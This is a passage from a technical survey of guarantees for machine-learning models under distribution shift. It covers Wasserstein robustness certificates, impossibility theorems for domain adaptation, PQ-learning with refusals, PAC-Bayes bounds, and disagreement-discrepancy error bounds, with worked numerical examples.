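Here m is the number of dimensions, and C and C′ are constants that depend on m and on how spread out the data are. The radius therefore shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m). For a million samples, this factor is 0.01 in three dimensions and 0.25 in ten. Some language models represent a text as a list of 768 numbers. In 768 dimensions the factor is about 0.98, so a million samples give a radius only 2% smaller than a single sample does. Halving the radius would take 2⁷⁶⁸ times as many samples, a number with 232 digits.

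A better estimator would not solve this problem. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result showing that when data are spread over all m dimensions, no distribution on N points approaches P faster than N^(−1/m), even if someone who knows P chooses the points. The rate improves if the data have a simpler structure. For example, if all the texts fell on a single line in the 768-dimensional space, the one-dimensional rate of N^(−1/2) would apply.

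Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn acknowledge that this radius is too large in practice, because the constants in the formula are larger than necessary and the computed limit may be valid even when P lies outside the set. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping, which repeatedly split or resample the data. Both methods use only data from P, so testers would have to add ρ to the resulting radius to cover a target at distance ρ from P.

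The dimension matters much less if the guarantee concerns the losses of particular models instead of every possible loss. For one fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, and a price γ chosen before testing, φ(z) is simply a number between 0 and 1 for each test case. The standard limit on the error of an average then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(Q) ≤ γρ + average of φ over n tests + √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)]

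With 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points, regardless of the number of dimensions. Here ρ covers only the real shift from P to Q, because the last term already accounts for sampling error.

Sinha and colleagues prove a similar bound that holds for all models in a class at once, so it remains valid for a model trained on the same data. Its error also shrinks as n^(−1/2), but it grows with the complexity of the class. For losses with a Lipschitz constant, the main term is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters. With a million parameters and 60,000 training images, √(d/n) is about 4, before multiplying by the constants.

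### The certificate of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi

These bounds require the true maximum in φ, since a search that stops too early gives a bound that is too low. Sinha and colleagues made the maximum easy to find for small shifts by using the squared distance as the cost and networks whose loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a limited rate. If γ is large enough, the subtracted penalty curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards, so the difference has a single peak that a computer can find by repeatedly moving uphill.

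Their training method moves each example to its peak and then adjusts the network to reduce the loss there. This took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The certificate is γρ plus the average of φ plus the sampling term. It holds for any radius ρ and is tightest when ρ equals the average cost of moving the examples to their peaks.

On artificial two-dimensional data, the certificate was almost equal to the measured worst case near that radius. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it stayed above the measured worst case. Sinha and colleagues left the sampling term out of both comparisons. They also give a version of the certificate without that term, which bounds the worst case around a particular set of test examples but not around P. They acknowledge that their bounds may be too large to be practical in security-critical applications.

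The MNIST network classified at least 99% of ordinary test images correctly, as did networks trained by the four other methods. It was better than the others at resisting small attacks, in which a program alters the pixels to cause an error. The penalty guaranteed a single peak for 98% of the training images. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ to protect against larger changes, the guarantee failed for more than 10% of those images. They describe the method as a heuristic in that range, and it did worse than some of the other methods against large attacks.

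The certificate also bounds the average of a smooth loss rather than the failure rate. A common choice is the log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. When the network chooses a wrong answer, p is at most ½, so the log loss is at least 0.69. A certified average log loss of 0.05 therefore limits the failure rate to about 7.2%.

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained a program to balance a pole on a moving cart and then changed the physics. Each trial ended after 400 steps, or earlier if the pole fell or the cart moved too far.

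| Environment | Average steps, ordinary training | Average steps, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Training against small disturbances helped the program handle large physical changes that were absent from its training. The experiment supports the training method but not the certificate, because Sinha and colleagues did not compute a bound for the new environments.

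### Robust preference training for language models

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies Wasserstein sets to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Raters have marked the better answer in each pair, and training makes the model favour that answer more strongly than a fixed reference model does. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed set of ratings can misrepresent users, because preferences differ between regions and groups and change over time. They developed one version of DPO with Wasserstein sets and another with KL sets, and report that both substantially improved the models' behaviour when preferences shifted.

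*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a KL set allows changes to the weights of existing pairs, while a Wasserstein set also allows moves to similar pairs that nobody has rated. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Sahu and Wells's similar extension of REBEL, another training algorithm. *TPO* (2026) separates changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts each group writes, and in the preferences themselves, on the grounds that earlier robust versions of DPO didn't model all three together.

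These methods may produce better models, but they don't provide certificates. A certificate requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas the DPO versions minimize approximations to it. Even a valid bound on the DPO loss would not directly limit how often the model fails in use, because that loss measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* adds that the transport cost may not reflect what people consider similar.

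### A cost function for images, text and actions

A useful cost function places two inputs close together only if they should have similar outputs. Distances between pixel values do this for very small changes to an image but are a poor guide for larger ones, because shifting a photograph slightly sideways alters nearly every pixel but not the correct label. Sinha and colleagues note that a large budget spread over all the pixels can make an image unrecognizable to people. Their framework also allows a cost that permits changes only within a small region, such as a sticker on a road sign.

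The number of words changed can be a misleading measure of the distance between two texts. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "Can I take paracetamol with warfarin?" differ by one word but call for different answers, while two paraphrases of one question may share hardly any words. Developers can instead measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents texts. The guarantee then depends on whether that model gives the two drug questions sufficiently different embeddings. Many points in the embedding space also correspond to no text, so the worst case may be an input that nobody could type.

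Labels cause a further problem. In their experiments on images, Sinha and colleagues let inputs move but kept labels fixed. If the ibuprofen question moves to the paracetamol question and keeps its old answer, a correct reply counts as a failure. Grading each reply against the question asked avoids this, but the loss then jumps wherever the model answers correctly for one drug and not the other. If the two questions are 0.01 apart, the Lipschitz constant is at least 100. With a radius of 0.05, the bound on the rise in risk is then at least 5, even though the loss can't exceed 1.

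Only the relative distances matter. Multiplying every distance by ten doesn't help, because the constant falls by a factor of ten but the same shift needs a radius ten times larger. The cost function has to put questions with different answers far apart while keeping the changes that happen in practice small. Developers need to know a lot about both the task and the model to construct one.

Sequences of actions are easier to handle when the environment follows known rules. Yang (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, studies systems in which the next state is a known function of the current state, the action and a random disturbance. The uncertainty set covers only the disturbances, and the worst-case distribution within the set may change at every step. Yang proves that a guarantee for one step extends to many steps with no loss of confidence. An assistant that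 browses websites and talks to users has no such known function, so its uncertainty set would have to cover how the sites and users respond.

Testers can also treat a whole sequence as a single case. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the duality theorem to several cost functions with a separate budget for each. Testers could then allow large changes in the timing of events but only small changes in their order. The Lipschitz constant may still be very large, because small differences can grow as a task proceeds. If a difference in what the assistant observes grows by 10% at each step, it is about 117 times larger after 50 steps.

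## What cannot be guaranteed, and what a model that may refuse can promise

All the bounds so far assume some connection between the target and the source, such as a small joint error λ, a cap on the density ratio or a chosen radius. Every method needs such an assumption if the model has to answer every input. If the model may refuse some inputs, weaker assumptions are enough, and several theorems limit its errors however much the inputs change. The drawback is refusals, extra computation or both.

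### The two-worlds argument

Suppose a set of inputs, A, has probability 0 under P and probability a under Q. Imagine two worlds with the same P and Q over the inputs and the same correct labels outside A. Inside A, the correct labels are all 0 in the first world and all 1 in the second.

A learning method receives labelled cases from P and perhaps unlabelled inputs from Q. These data have the same distribution in both worlds, so they cannot be used to determine which world is real. Whatever the trained classifier outputs for an input in A is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its target risks in the two worlds therefore sum to at least a, so at least one of them is a/2 or more. This bound holds for samples of any size.

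With k possible answers, there are k such worlds, and the average risk is at least a × (1 − 1/k). If 5% of prompts in use are in Swahili and none of the source prompts are, this lower bound is 2.5% for yes-or-no questions and close to 5% for questions with many possible answers.

The minimum is higher for a certificate on a finished model. The model's answers in A may all be right or all be wrong, and a valid limit has to hold in both cases, so it can't be lower than a. A failure of overlap on 5% of traffic therefore adds the full 5 percentage points to an importance-weighted limit.

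The argument treats every labelling of A as possible, which may be too pessimistic. Dong, Liu and Mao, in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead give each possible world a probability. They measure how uncertain the target labels remain once the learner has its samples, and prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's risk. If the two worlds are equally likely, the uncertainty about an input in A is one bit. If background knowledge, which has to come from outside the samples, makes one world 99% likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.08 bits and the likelier answer is wrong only 1% of the time.

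### Covariate shift with one other assumption

Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because in each a single rule labels source and target inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift combined with either a small λ or a small HΔH-divergence is not enough to guarantee successful adaptation. In each case, the paper constructs source and target distributions for which, given any learning method and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target gives an error of at least ½ with probability at least ½.

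Both constructions use classifiers that output 1 for numbers below a threshold and 0 for the rest. In the construction with a small divergence, 2,000 points lie in a row, and the source uses the odd-numbered points while the target uses the even-numbered ones. Two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval, and the numbers of source and target points in any interval differ by at most one, so the divergence adds only 0.001 to the bound. All source points have the label 0, while the target points all have the label 0 in one world and 1 in the other. λ is therefore 0 in the first world and 1 in the second, but the samples are the same in both.

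In an example with a small λ, the source inputs are spread between 0 and 1, and each is labelled 0 if it lies between 0.97 and 0.99, and 1 otherwise. The target inputs all lie between 0.99 and 1, where source and target again use alternate points. The target labels are either all 1 or all 0.

| Classifier | Source error | Target error if the labels are 1 | Target error if the labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
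| Outputs 1 everywhere | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Outputs 1 only below 0.97 | 1% | 100% | 0% |

λ is at most 0.02 in either world, so a good classifier exists, but the samples don't reveal which one it is. The bound gives the same warning, because here the divergence adds 0.99.

Source and target have no points in common in these examples, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that the outcome would be the same if every target point had a very small source probability. They also explain that covariate shift helps so little because it restricts only the labels of inputs that occur in both distributions. When there are far more possible inputs than samples, the two samples will probably share no inputs, so almost any observed labels are consistent with covariate shift. A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, which makes covariate shift redundant.

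In a related pair of examples about importance weighting, the source labels are as before, but the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target inputs evenly between 0.99 and 1. Ordinary training chooses 0.97, the threshold with the lowest source error. Under covariate shift the target labels are 1, so this classifier is wrong on every target input, while weighted training finds one that is right on all of them. If the target labels are 0 instead, ordinary training gets every target input right and weighted training gets every one wrong. The method receives the same data in both cases, so the data cannot show whether weighting will help.

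### How many samples adaptation can require

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves a negative result even under much stronger assumptions. It assumes that covariate shift holds, that the divergence is 0, and that no input is more than twice as likely under Q as under P. The class contains only two classifiers, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1, and the learner only has to find out which of them is perfect on the target.

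Let N be the number of possible inputs. For ε + δ below ½, no method can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ unless the source and target samples together contain at least this many cases:

√[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N]

With ε and δ both 0.05, a million possible inputs require about 900 samples. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word strings, which require about 9 × 10³⁹ samples.

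A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose P is uniform over all N inputs, half with the label 1 and half with the label 0, and Q is uniform over one of these halves. With a single labelled target input, the learner could tell which half it is. Without one, the learner needs a target input that also occurs in the labelled source sample, and such repeats become likely only after about √N draws.

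The cap on the density ratio doesn't help here, because both classifiers are wrong on half the source, and doubling that error only bounds their target error at 100%. But if the class contains a perfect classifier for the source, a cap makes learning possible without target data, as Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. The hard case would also be easy if the learner knew the density ratios, since the weighted source errors of the two classifiers would be 0% and 100%. The learner needs the samples to estimate those ratios.

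Similar inputs often have the same label, but even then the number of samples needed can be very large. Suppose each input has d features, each a number between 0 and 1, and inputs with different labels are always at least 1/L apart. A second theorem of Ben-David and Urner replaces N by (L + 1)ᵈ. If L = 3, the minimum is about 940,000 samples for 20 features and nearly a trillion for 40.

There are positive results too, but they can also require enormous samples. One method gives each target input the label of the nearest source example and uses no target data. Under a cap of B on the density ratio, Redko and colleagues give a sufficient number of labelled source examples:

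(4BL√d/(εδ))^(d+1)

For only two features, with L = 3, B = 2 and both ε and δ equal to 0.1, that is about 39 billion.

Unlabelled target inputs can reduce the number of labels needed. Ben-David and Urner show that in some settings most of the sample can be unlabelled, and the number of labelled examples needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. Their algorithm divides the input space into small boxes, discards source examples from boxes that contain no target inputs, and chooses the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the remaining ones.

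Target inputs may even be necessary. In an example from Redko and colleagues, three equally likely source points lie on a line and have the labels 1, 0 and 1, so no linear classifier gets all three right. The target contains only the middle point and one outer point. Only a sample of target inputs can show which outer point is absent from the target, and therefore which one the classifier can safely get wrong.

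### Aligned features with opposite labels

Domain-adversarial training is meant to make source and target features indistinguishable while keeping the source error low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where it achieves both goals perfectly, yet the classifier is wrong on every target input.

The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have the label 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have the label 1. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ labels all source and target inputs correctly, so λ is 0.

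Suppose the network's early layers add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the label 1 belongs to features above ½ in the source and to features below ½ in the target. Any classifier that uses these features is right on one distribution wherever it is wrong on the other, so its two errors sum to 1. λ has therefore risen from 0 to 1, which makes the HΔH bound vacuous, and nothing measured during training shows this.

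Alignment would have worked if the early layers had reversed the sign of each source input instead of adding 1. The features would again match perfectly, and the label 1 would belong to features below ½ in both distributions. The two alignments have the same source error and the same distance between features, and we can tell which one is right only from target labels.

A 2019 paper by Johansson and colleagues, which Redko and colleagues summarize, traces such failures partly to lost information. In Zhao's example, the source input −0.3 has the label 1 and the target input 1.7 has the label 0, but both become the feature 0.7, so no later layer can separate them. In the extreme case, a network that turns every input into the same number aligns any two distributions but makes all the labels unpredictable. Johansson and colleagues derive a bound that accounts for this lost information, using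 the classifier's performance in regions where source data are dense enough.

Alignment also causes errors when the labels occur in different proportions. Suppose the features have the same distribution under P and Q. Any classifier then outputs "influenza" equally often in both, say for a share s of patients. If 5% of patients have influenza in the source and 30% in the target, the source error is at least the gap between s and 5%, and the target error is at least the gap between s and 30%. The two errors must sum to at least 25%, and a classifier with no source error is wrong on at least 25% of target patients. If the alignment is imperfect, the outputs can differ in frequency by up to the total variation distance between the features:

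R(P) + R(Q) ≥ difference in label shares − TV(features)

Zhao and colleagues prove an information-theoretic lower bound with the same trade-off and report that experiments on real datasets agreed with it. They recommend aligning label proportions as well as features.

### A guarantee with refusals

The two-worlds argument requires the model to answer. As Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, explain, Goldwasser and colleagues dropped this requirement in 2020 with a model of learning called PQ-learning. The learner receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs, and produces a classifier that may answer 0, answer 1 or refuse. P and Q can be any two distributions over the inputs. The correct rule must be the same for both and must belong to a known class, C, with a finite VC dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier then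 satisfies two conditions:

- It gives wrong answers on at most a share ε of target inputs.
- It refuses at most a share ε of source inputs.

The second condition prevents the classifier from refusing everything. No similar limit is possible for the target in general, because the target inputs may all be unlike anything in the source. But the probability of a refusal, like that of any event, can differ between P and Q by at most the total variation distance:

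refusals under Q ≤ ε + TV(P, Q)

The simplest bound for a model that always answers adds the same distance to the failure rate. If the distance is 0.05 and ε is 1%, the classifier is wrong on at most 1% of target inputs and refuses at most 6%. The 1% is a share of all target inputs, including those it refuses, so if a larger shift leads it to refuse 90% of inputs, up to 10% of its answers may be wrong.

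Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier on the source data. It then searches C for a second classifier that agrees with the source data but disagrees with the first on many target inputs, and refuses the inputs on which the two disagree. It repeats the search until no such classifier is left. The correct rule is in C and agrees with the source data, so if it still differed from the trained classifier on many of the remaining target inputs, the search would have found it. The trained classifier therefore makes few errors on the inputs that remain.

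For example, suppose C consists of threshold classifiers, and the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, with the label 1, and from 0.6 to 1, with the label 0. The target inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 fits the source data, so the labels in that gap are in doubt, and the classifier refuses inputs there, which make up 20% of the target. If the gap were between 0.1 and 0.3 instead, with the label 1 on both sides, every threshold that fits would output 1 there, so the classifier could answer even though the source data contained no inputs from the gap.

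This depends on C containing the correct rule. If the true labels between 0.1 and 0.3 were 0, no threshold classifier would match them, and the model would answer wrongly without refusing. A richer class makes the assumption safer, but more of its classifiers fit the source data, which leads to more refusals. If C contains every possible rule, the model has to refuse nearly every input that is not in the source data.

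### The computational price of refusing well

Rejectron's search requires a method that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on arbitrarily labelled data, and for many classes no efficient method is known. Kalai and Kanade's Slice-and-Dice algorithm uses an easier task instead. It trains a classifier and separates the inputs it classifies as 0 from those it classifies as 1. Within each group, it trains further classifiers to flag target inputs but almost no source inputs, and refuses whatever they flag.

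Kalai and Kanade use linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin to show why the algorithm must separate the points by predicted label. The source contains two opposite points, u and −u, and the target contains those two and another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of v and −v cannot be inferred from those of u and −u, so the model should refuse to classify the second pair. But each of these classifiers gives opposite outputs to opposite points, so none can flag both v and −v without also flagging u or −u. Once the algorithm has separated the points by predicted label, each part contains one point from each pair, and a linear classifier can flag the point from the second pair without flagging the other.

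Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ-learning is computationally equivalent to reliable learning, in which the learner must almost entirely avoid one kind of error, such as false alarms. PQ-learning appears to be harder than ordinary learning but easier than learning with arbitrary noise. Kalai and Kanade show that it is feasible for parities, rules that check whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1, although no efficient method is known for learning parities with noise. Conjunctions, which require several conditions to hold at once, are easy to learn without a shift, but they consider efficient PQ-learning of conjunctions unlikely because it would solve a long-standing open problem about learning rules that join many conjunctions with "or".

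### Accepting or rejecting the whole target sample

A learner can also test the target sample and refuse all of it, instead of refusing single inputs. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) defines this approach, called TDS learning. The learner again receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs, then either refuses the target sample or accepts it and produces a classifier. If it accepts, then with high probability the classifier's target error is at most ε plus an amount that depends on λ. The learner must accept with high probability if source and target inputs have the same distribution.

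In principle, a learner could accept whenever the HΔH-divergence between the two samples is small. But this divergence is intractable to compute for many classes, so researchers studying TDS learning look for tests that need less computation and are still sufficient to justify accepting.

For linear models that predict a number, a test can work with little computation. The average squared difference between two such models depends on the inputs only through the averages of products of two features. With 10 features there are 55 such averages, which are easy to estimate from unlabelled data. Suppose the test finds that no two linear models have an average squared difference more than 10% larger on the target than on the source. If the trained model has a root-mean-square error of 0.10 on the source, and some linear model has an error of 0.02 on both distributions, the root-mean-square difference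 between the two models is at most 0.12 on the source and 0.126 on the target. The trained model's target error is then at most 0.146, apart from sampling error.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient TDS algorithms for broad classes of nonconvex regression problems. One runs in polynomial time and covers neural networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units, which turn any number into a value between 0 and 1. The source inputs must be bounded and hypercontractive (a limit on how heavy the tails of their distribution can be), but the target distribution can be anything. This result does not cover networks with many hidden layers. For bounded source distributions, the paper's algorithms are as fast as the best known methods for learning without a shift.

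The definition requires the learner to accept if the inputs haven't shifted at all, but lets it reject any shift it detects, even a harmless one. In the linear example, an irrelevant date stamp found only in the target inputs would make the learner reject them. The test also can't detect reversed answers, which the theorem covers only through λ.

### Checking a random sample of the cases in use

If testers can obtain correct labels for some target cases, they no longer need to assume anything about the correct rule. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this idea to electricity grids. Operators need to know whether the loss of any single line would overload another. Simulating every outage in full takes too long, so they use a quick linear approximation to find the dangerous outages and skip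 the others.

In each control period, Manoharan's method draws a random sample of the possible outages and simulates them in full. It then tries a series of thresholds on the quick danger score, starting with the strictest. For each threshold, it calculates from the sample an upper confidence limit on the overload rate among the outages that would be skipped. It stops at the first threshold whose limit exceeds a chosen budget, returns to the previous threshold, and simulates all outages that score above it.

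The guarantee holds under any shift because the sample comes from the same cases that the certificate covers. If the quick approximation is poor, the method simply has to simulate more outages. By the 3/n rule, about 20 simulated outages without an overload are enough for a 15% limit at 95% confidence.

Manoharan tested the method on three public grid models with a budget of 15%. A fixed threshold chosen from past data failed on two of them after the shift, where 50% to 86% of the skipped outages caused overloads. On the largest grid under stress, the approximation predicted no overload for 97% of outages, but every one of those outages caused one. The audited method stayed within the budget on all three grids and cut full simulations by 29% to 75%.

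The budget limits the share of skipped outages that cause overloads, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular outage is safe. The method also needs a trusted way to label the sampled cases. For grids, the full simulation provides this. For an assistant, experts would have to grade a random sample of the answers it gives in actual use, at least 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%, and grade a new sample whenever that use changed.

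## What the bounds give when computed on neural networks

Researchers who prove bounds for a change of distribution seldom calculate them. Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 domain adaptation bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed a whole bound from data. Their calculations on neural networks gave vacuous results until they tightened the bounds with a method from PAC-Bayesian theory. Other researchers have since obtained informative numbers for large networks, but each result relies on an assumption that unlabelled target data can't confirm.

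### Which bounds testers can compute

Of the 25 bounds, 22 contain a term that requires target labels, usually a version of the joint error λ. Many also require a maximum over every model in the hypothesis class, which nobody knows how to find for neural networks.

Three bounds remained. The first, published by Germain and colleagues in 2016, multiplies part of the source error by the largest density ratio, B. The second is the importance weighting bound of Cortes and colleagues. The third adds a distance between the source and target inputs. Breitholtz and Johansson used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of inputs within each sample to their similarity across the two samples. They rewrote the second and third as PAC-Bayes bounds because the original versions use measures of the model class's richness that are intractable for neural networks. They also included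 Germain's additive bound from 2013 for comparison only, and supplied the target labels it needs.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and data-dependent priors

For neural networks, a PAC-Bayes bound uses two distributions over networks. The testers fix the first, called the prior, before they see the evaluation data, and training produces the second, the posterior. K is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. With m labelled source examples, importance weights no larger than B, and probability at least 1 − δ:

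average R(Q) ≤ (1/γ) × average weighted error + B × [K + ln(1/δ)]/[2γ(1 − γ)m]

The averages are over networks drawn from the posterior, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that balances the two terms. Breitholtz and Johansson use normal distributions with equal variance for the prior and the posterior, so K is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. If the prior is centred on a randomly initialized network, training moves the parameters far from that centre and K becomes very large.

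A data-dependent prior starts much closer to the posterior. Breitholtz and Johansson set aside a fraction of the source data, often 30%, trained a network on it for one pass, and centred the prior on that network. They then continued training on all the source data for up to five passes, centred the posterior on the final network, and computed the bound on the examples not used for the prior. The bound stays valid because the prior doesn't depend on those examples.

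A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose B is 11, the weighted error is 5%, and the bound is computed from 40,000 examples. If K is 20,000, the bound at 95% confidence is about 11, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 1. If a better prior reduces K to 100, the bound falls to 14%.

### Results on digits and X-rays

Breitholtz and Johansson chose conditions that favour the bounds. Their first task used MNIST and MNIST-M, which has the same handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the source, MNIST-M supplied one-twelfth of the zeros, and its share rose by a twelfth with each digit, reaching ten-twelfths of the nines. The target contained the remaining images. In the second task, the network had to recognize chest X-rays with no finding. The source combined one collection of X-rays with 20%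 of a second collection, and the target was the other 80% of the second. Covariate shift and overlap held by construction in both tasks, and the largest density ratio was about 11.

With ordinary priors, all four bounds exceeded 1 on both tasks. With data-dependent priors, some fell below 1. The additive bound was the lowest overall, but testers without target labels can't compute it. The second lowest, the importance weighting bound, was only slightly higher and was the tightest those testers could use.

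Importance weighting did well because, with correct weights, its first term equals the target error on average. Only the second term makes the bound loose, and a good prior keeps that term small even after multiplication by 11. Germain's multiplicative bound applies the largest ratio to errors on all inputs, including those that are rarer in the target than in the source. The MMD bound adds a distance that depends only on the inputs, so neither a better network nor a better prior can reduce it.

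The experiment shows that a tight bound is possible when the testers know the shift exactly. Breitholtz and Johansson mixed the images themselves, so they could calculate the weights from the proportions they had used. Testers of a deployed model would have to estimate the weights, and Breitholtz and Johansson warn that even small errors in those estimates could matter a lot. They also point out that many standard benchmarks violate overlap. Photographed house numbers and handwritten digits, for instance, have almost nothing in common at the pixel level.

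### A critic that disagrees with the deployed model

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, avoid density ratios altogether. Their method, DIS², starts from the HΔH-divergence, which compares the worst pair of models in a class. They fix one member of the pair to be the deployed model, h, and train the other, called the critic, to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

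Δ(h, h′) = D(Q, h, h′) − D(P, h, h′)

If h′ were the true labelling rule, the two disagreement rates would be the error rates of h, so R(Q, h) is exactly R(P, h) plus the discrepancy between h and the true rule. Nobody can calculate that discrepancy without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that it is no larger than the discrepancy of the critic they find. With n source and m target examples, this gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

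R(Q, h) ≤ source error + Δ(h, critic) + √[(n + 4m) ln(1/δ)/(2nm)]

The source error and the discrepancy are measured on held-out samples. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 5% of source images, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source images and 30% of target images, so the discrepancy is 28%. With 10,000 images from each distribution and 99% confidence, the sampling term is 3.4%, so the bound on the target error is about 36%.

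The word "almost" is in the title because of this assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from the sampling term, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They defend it by arguing that the critic, unlike the true rule, is chosen to make the model look as bad as possible. The critic is a linear classifier that uses the deployed network's features, and earlier experiments suggest that such classifiers can come close to the true rule even after large shifts. The argument also assumes that one rule labels both distributions, so the bound would miss the change in the earlier example of reversed answers.

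Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, including satellite photographs and medical images, with several ways of training the deployed model. They report the results for domain-adversarial training separately. The table gives the share of cases in which the true error was within the limit, and the average gap between the limit and the true error in percentage points.

| Method | Limit held, domain-adversarial training | Limit held, other training | Average gap, domain-adversarial training | Average gap, other training |
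|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic uses all features | 100% | 100% | 19.2 | 28.1 |
| Critic uses only class scores | 75.0% | 98.9% | 9.4 | 15.0 |
| Class scores, no sampling term | 41.7% | 75.6% | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Estimate from the model's confidence (ATC) | 18.3% | 30.0% | 8.4 | 6.7 |

For models without domain-adversarial training, ATC, a rival method, was closer to the true error on average than DIS², but it underestimated the error in 70% of those cases. DIS² gave informative limits even where accuracy had dropped by as much as 70 percentage points. Part of the gap between its limits and the true error came from small samples, since some targets had as few as 68 images, for which the sampling term alone is about 19 percentage points.

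Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the weaker results for domain-adversarial training. A critic with a large discrepancy could be used to tell target inputs from source inputs, and this training removes the features that make that possible. The discrepancy can therefore be small even if the training has aligned target inputs with the wrong source classes.

The success rates are a weaker guarantee than the theorem's stated confidence. The percentages for the other training methods are consistent with a total of 90 combinations of shift and model. Even if 90 independent cases produced no violations, the 3/n rule would only bound the violation rate below about 3.3%, and combinations that share a dataset are not independent. The figure would also apply only to new shifts that resemble these benchmarks, all of which involve images and a fixed list of classes. Restricting the critic to class scores made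 the bound tighter, but restricting it further eventually made the bound invalid. Rosenfeld and Garg found that an overly restricted critic learns much more slowly, which gives an approximate warning of this problem without target labels.

### When training misses the worst critic

The bound is only as reliable as the search for the critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss Rosenfeld and Garg use to train the critic can miss the largest discrepancy when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

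An unrestricted critic should agree with the deployed model on inputs more likely under the source and disagree on inputs more likely under the target. Training can't maximize the number of disagreements directly, because tiny changes to the critic usually leave that number unchanged. Rosenfeld and Garg's smooth loss instead pushes the critic's score for the deployed model's answer below the average score of the other classes. With k classes, the critic that minimizes the combined loss agrees with the model on inputs whose source probability is between k/(2k − 2) and 1 times their target probability, even though it should disagree there. For ten classes, that range is 0.56 to 1.

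Suppose a group of inputs makes up 40% of the source and 50% of the target, and every input in it has the same source-to-target ratio of 0.8. Disagreeing on the whole group would add 10 percentage points to the discrepancy. If the critic agrees on the whole group instead, it adds nothing, and the computed bound could be 10 points too low.

Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss for target inputs, −ln(1 − s), where s is the probability that the critic gives to the deployed model's answer. They state a theorem that minimizing this loss together with the usual loss for agreement on the source maximizes the true discrepancy for any number of classes. The theorem seems to need a condition on how the critic picks its answer. In the ten-class example, the combined loss is lowest when s is 44%, however the critic divides the other 56%. If it divides them evenly among the other nine classes,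 the deployed model's answer is still the most probable one, and the critic agrees where it should disagree. Requiring the critic to choose another class whenever s is below 50% would solve this.

The new loss worked better in practice. Marchant and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments with 130 combinations of shift and model, and found the largest discrepancy with their loss in almost 80% of them. Its bounds were also more reliable at most confidence levels. But at very high confidence levels, the bounds from both losses failed more often than they should have.

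In a harder test, an attacker altered target images to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. On eight datasets, the new loss gave a larger discrepancy than any other method in 87.5% of cases with no altered images and in all cases with half the images altered. A larger discrepancy doesn't guarantee a valid bound, and Marchant and colleagues say these attacks show that the assumption behind the bound can fail in practice.

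### Certificates that treat the model as a black box

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, return to uncertainty sets and measure the radius with the Hellinger distance, H, an f-divergence that ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common:

H² = 1 − Σ √(p(x, y) × q(x, y))

The certificate needs only the mean and variance of the loss on source data. It makes no assumption about the model's structure, so its cost doesn't grow with the difficulty of analysing the network. For a failure rate, writing a = 1 − ρ², their bound simplifies to:

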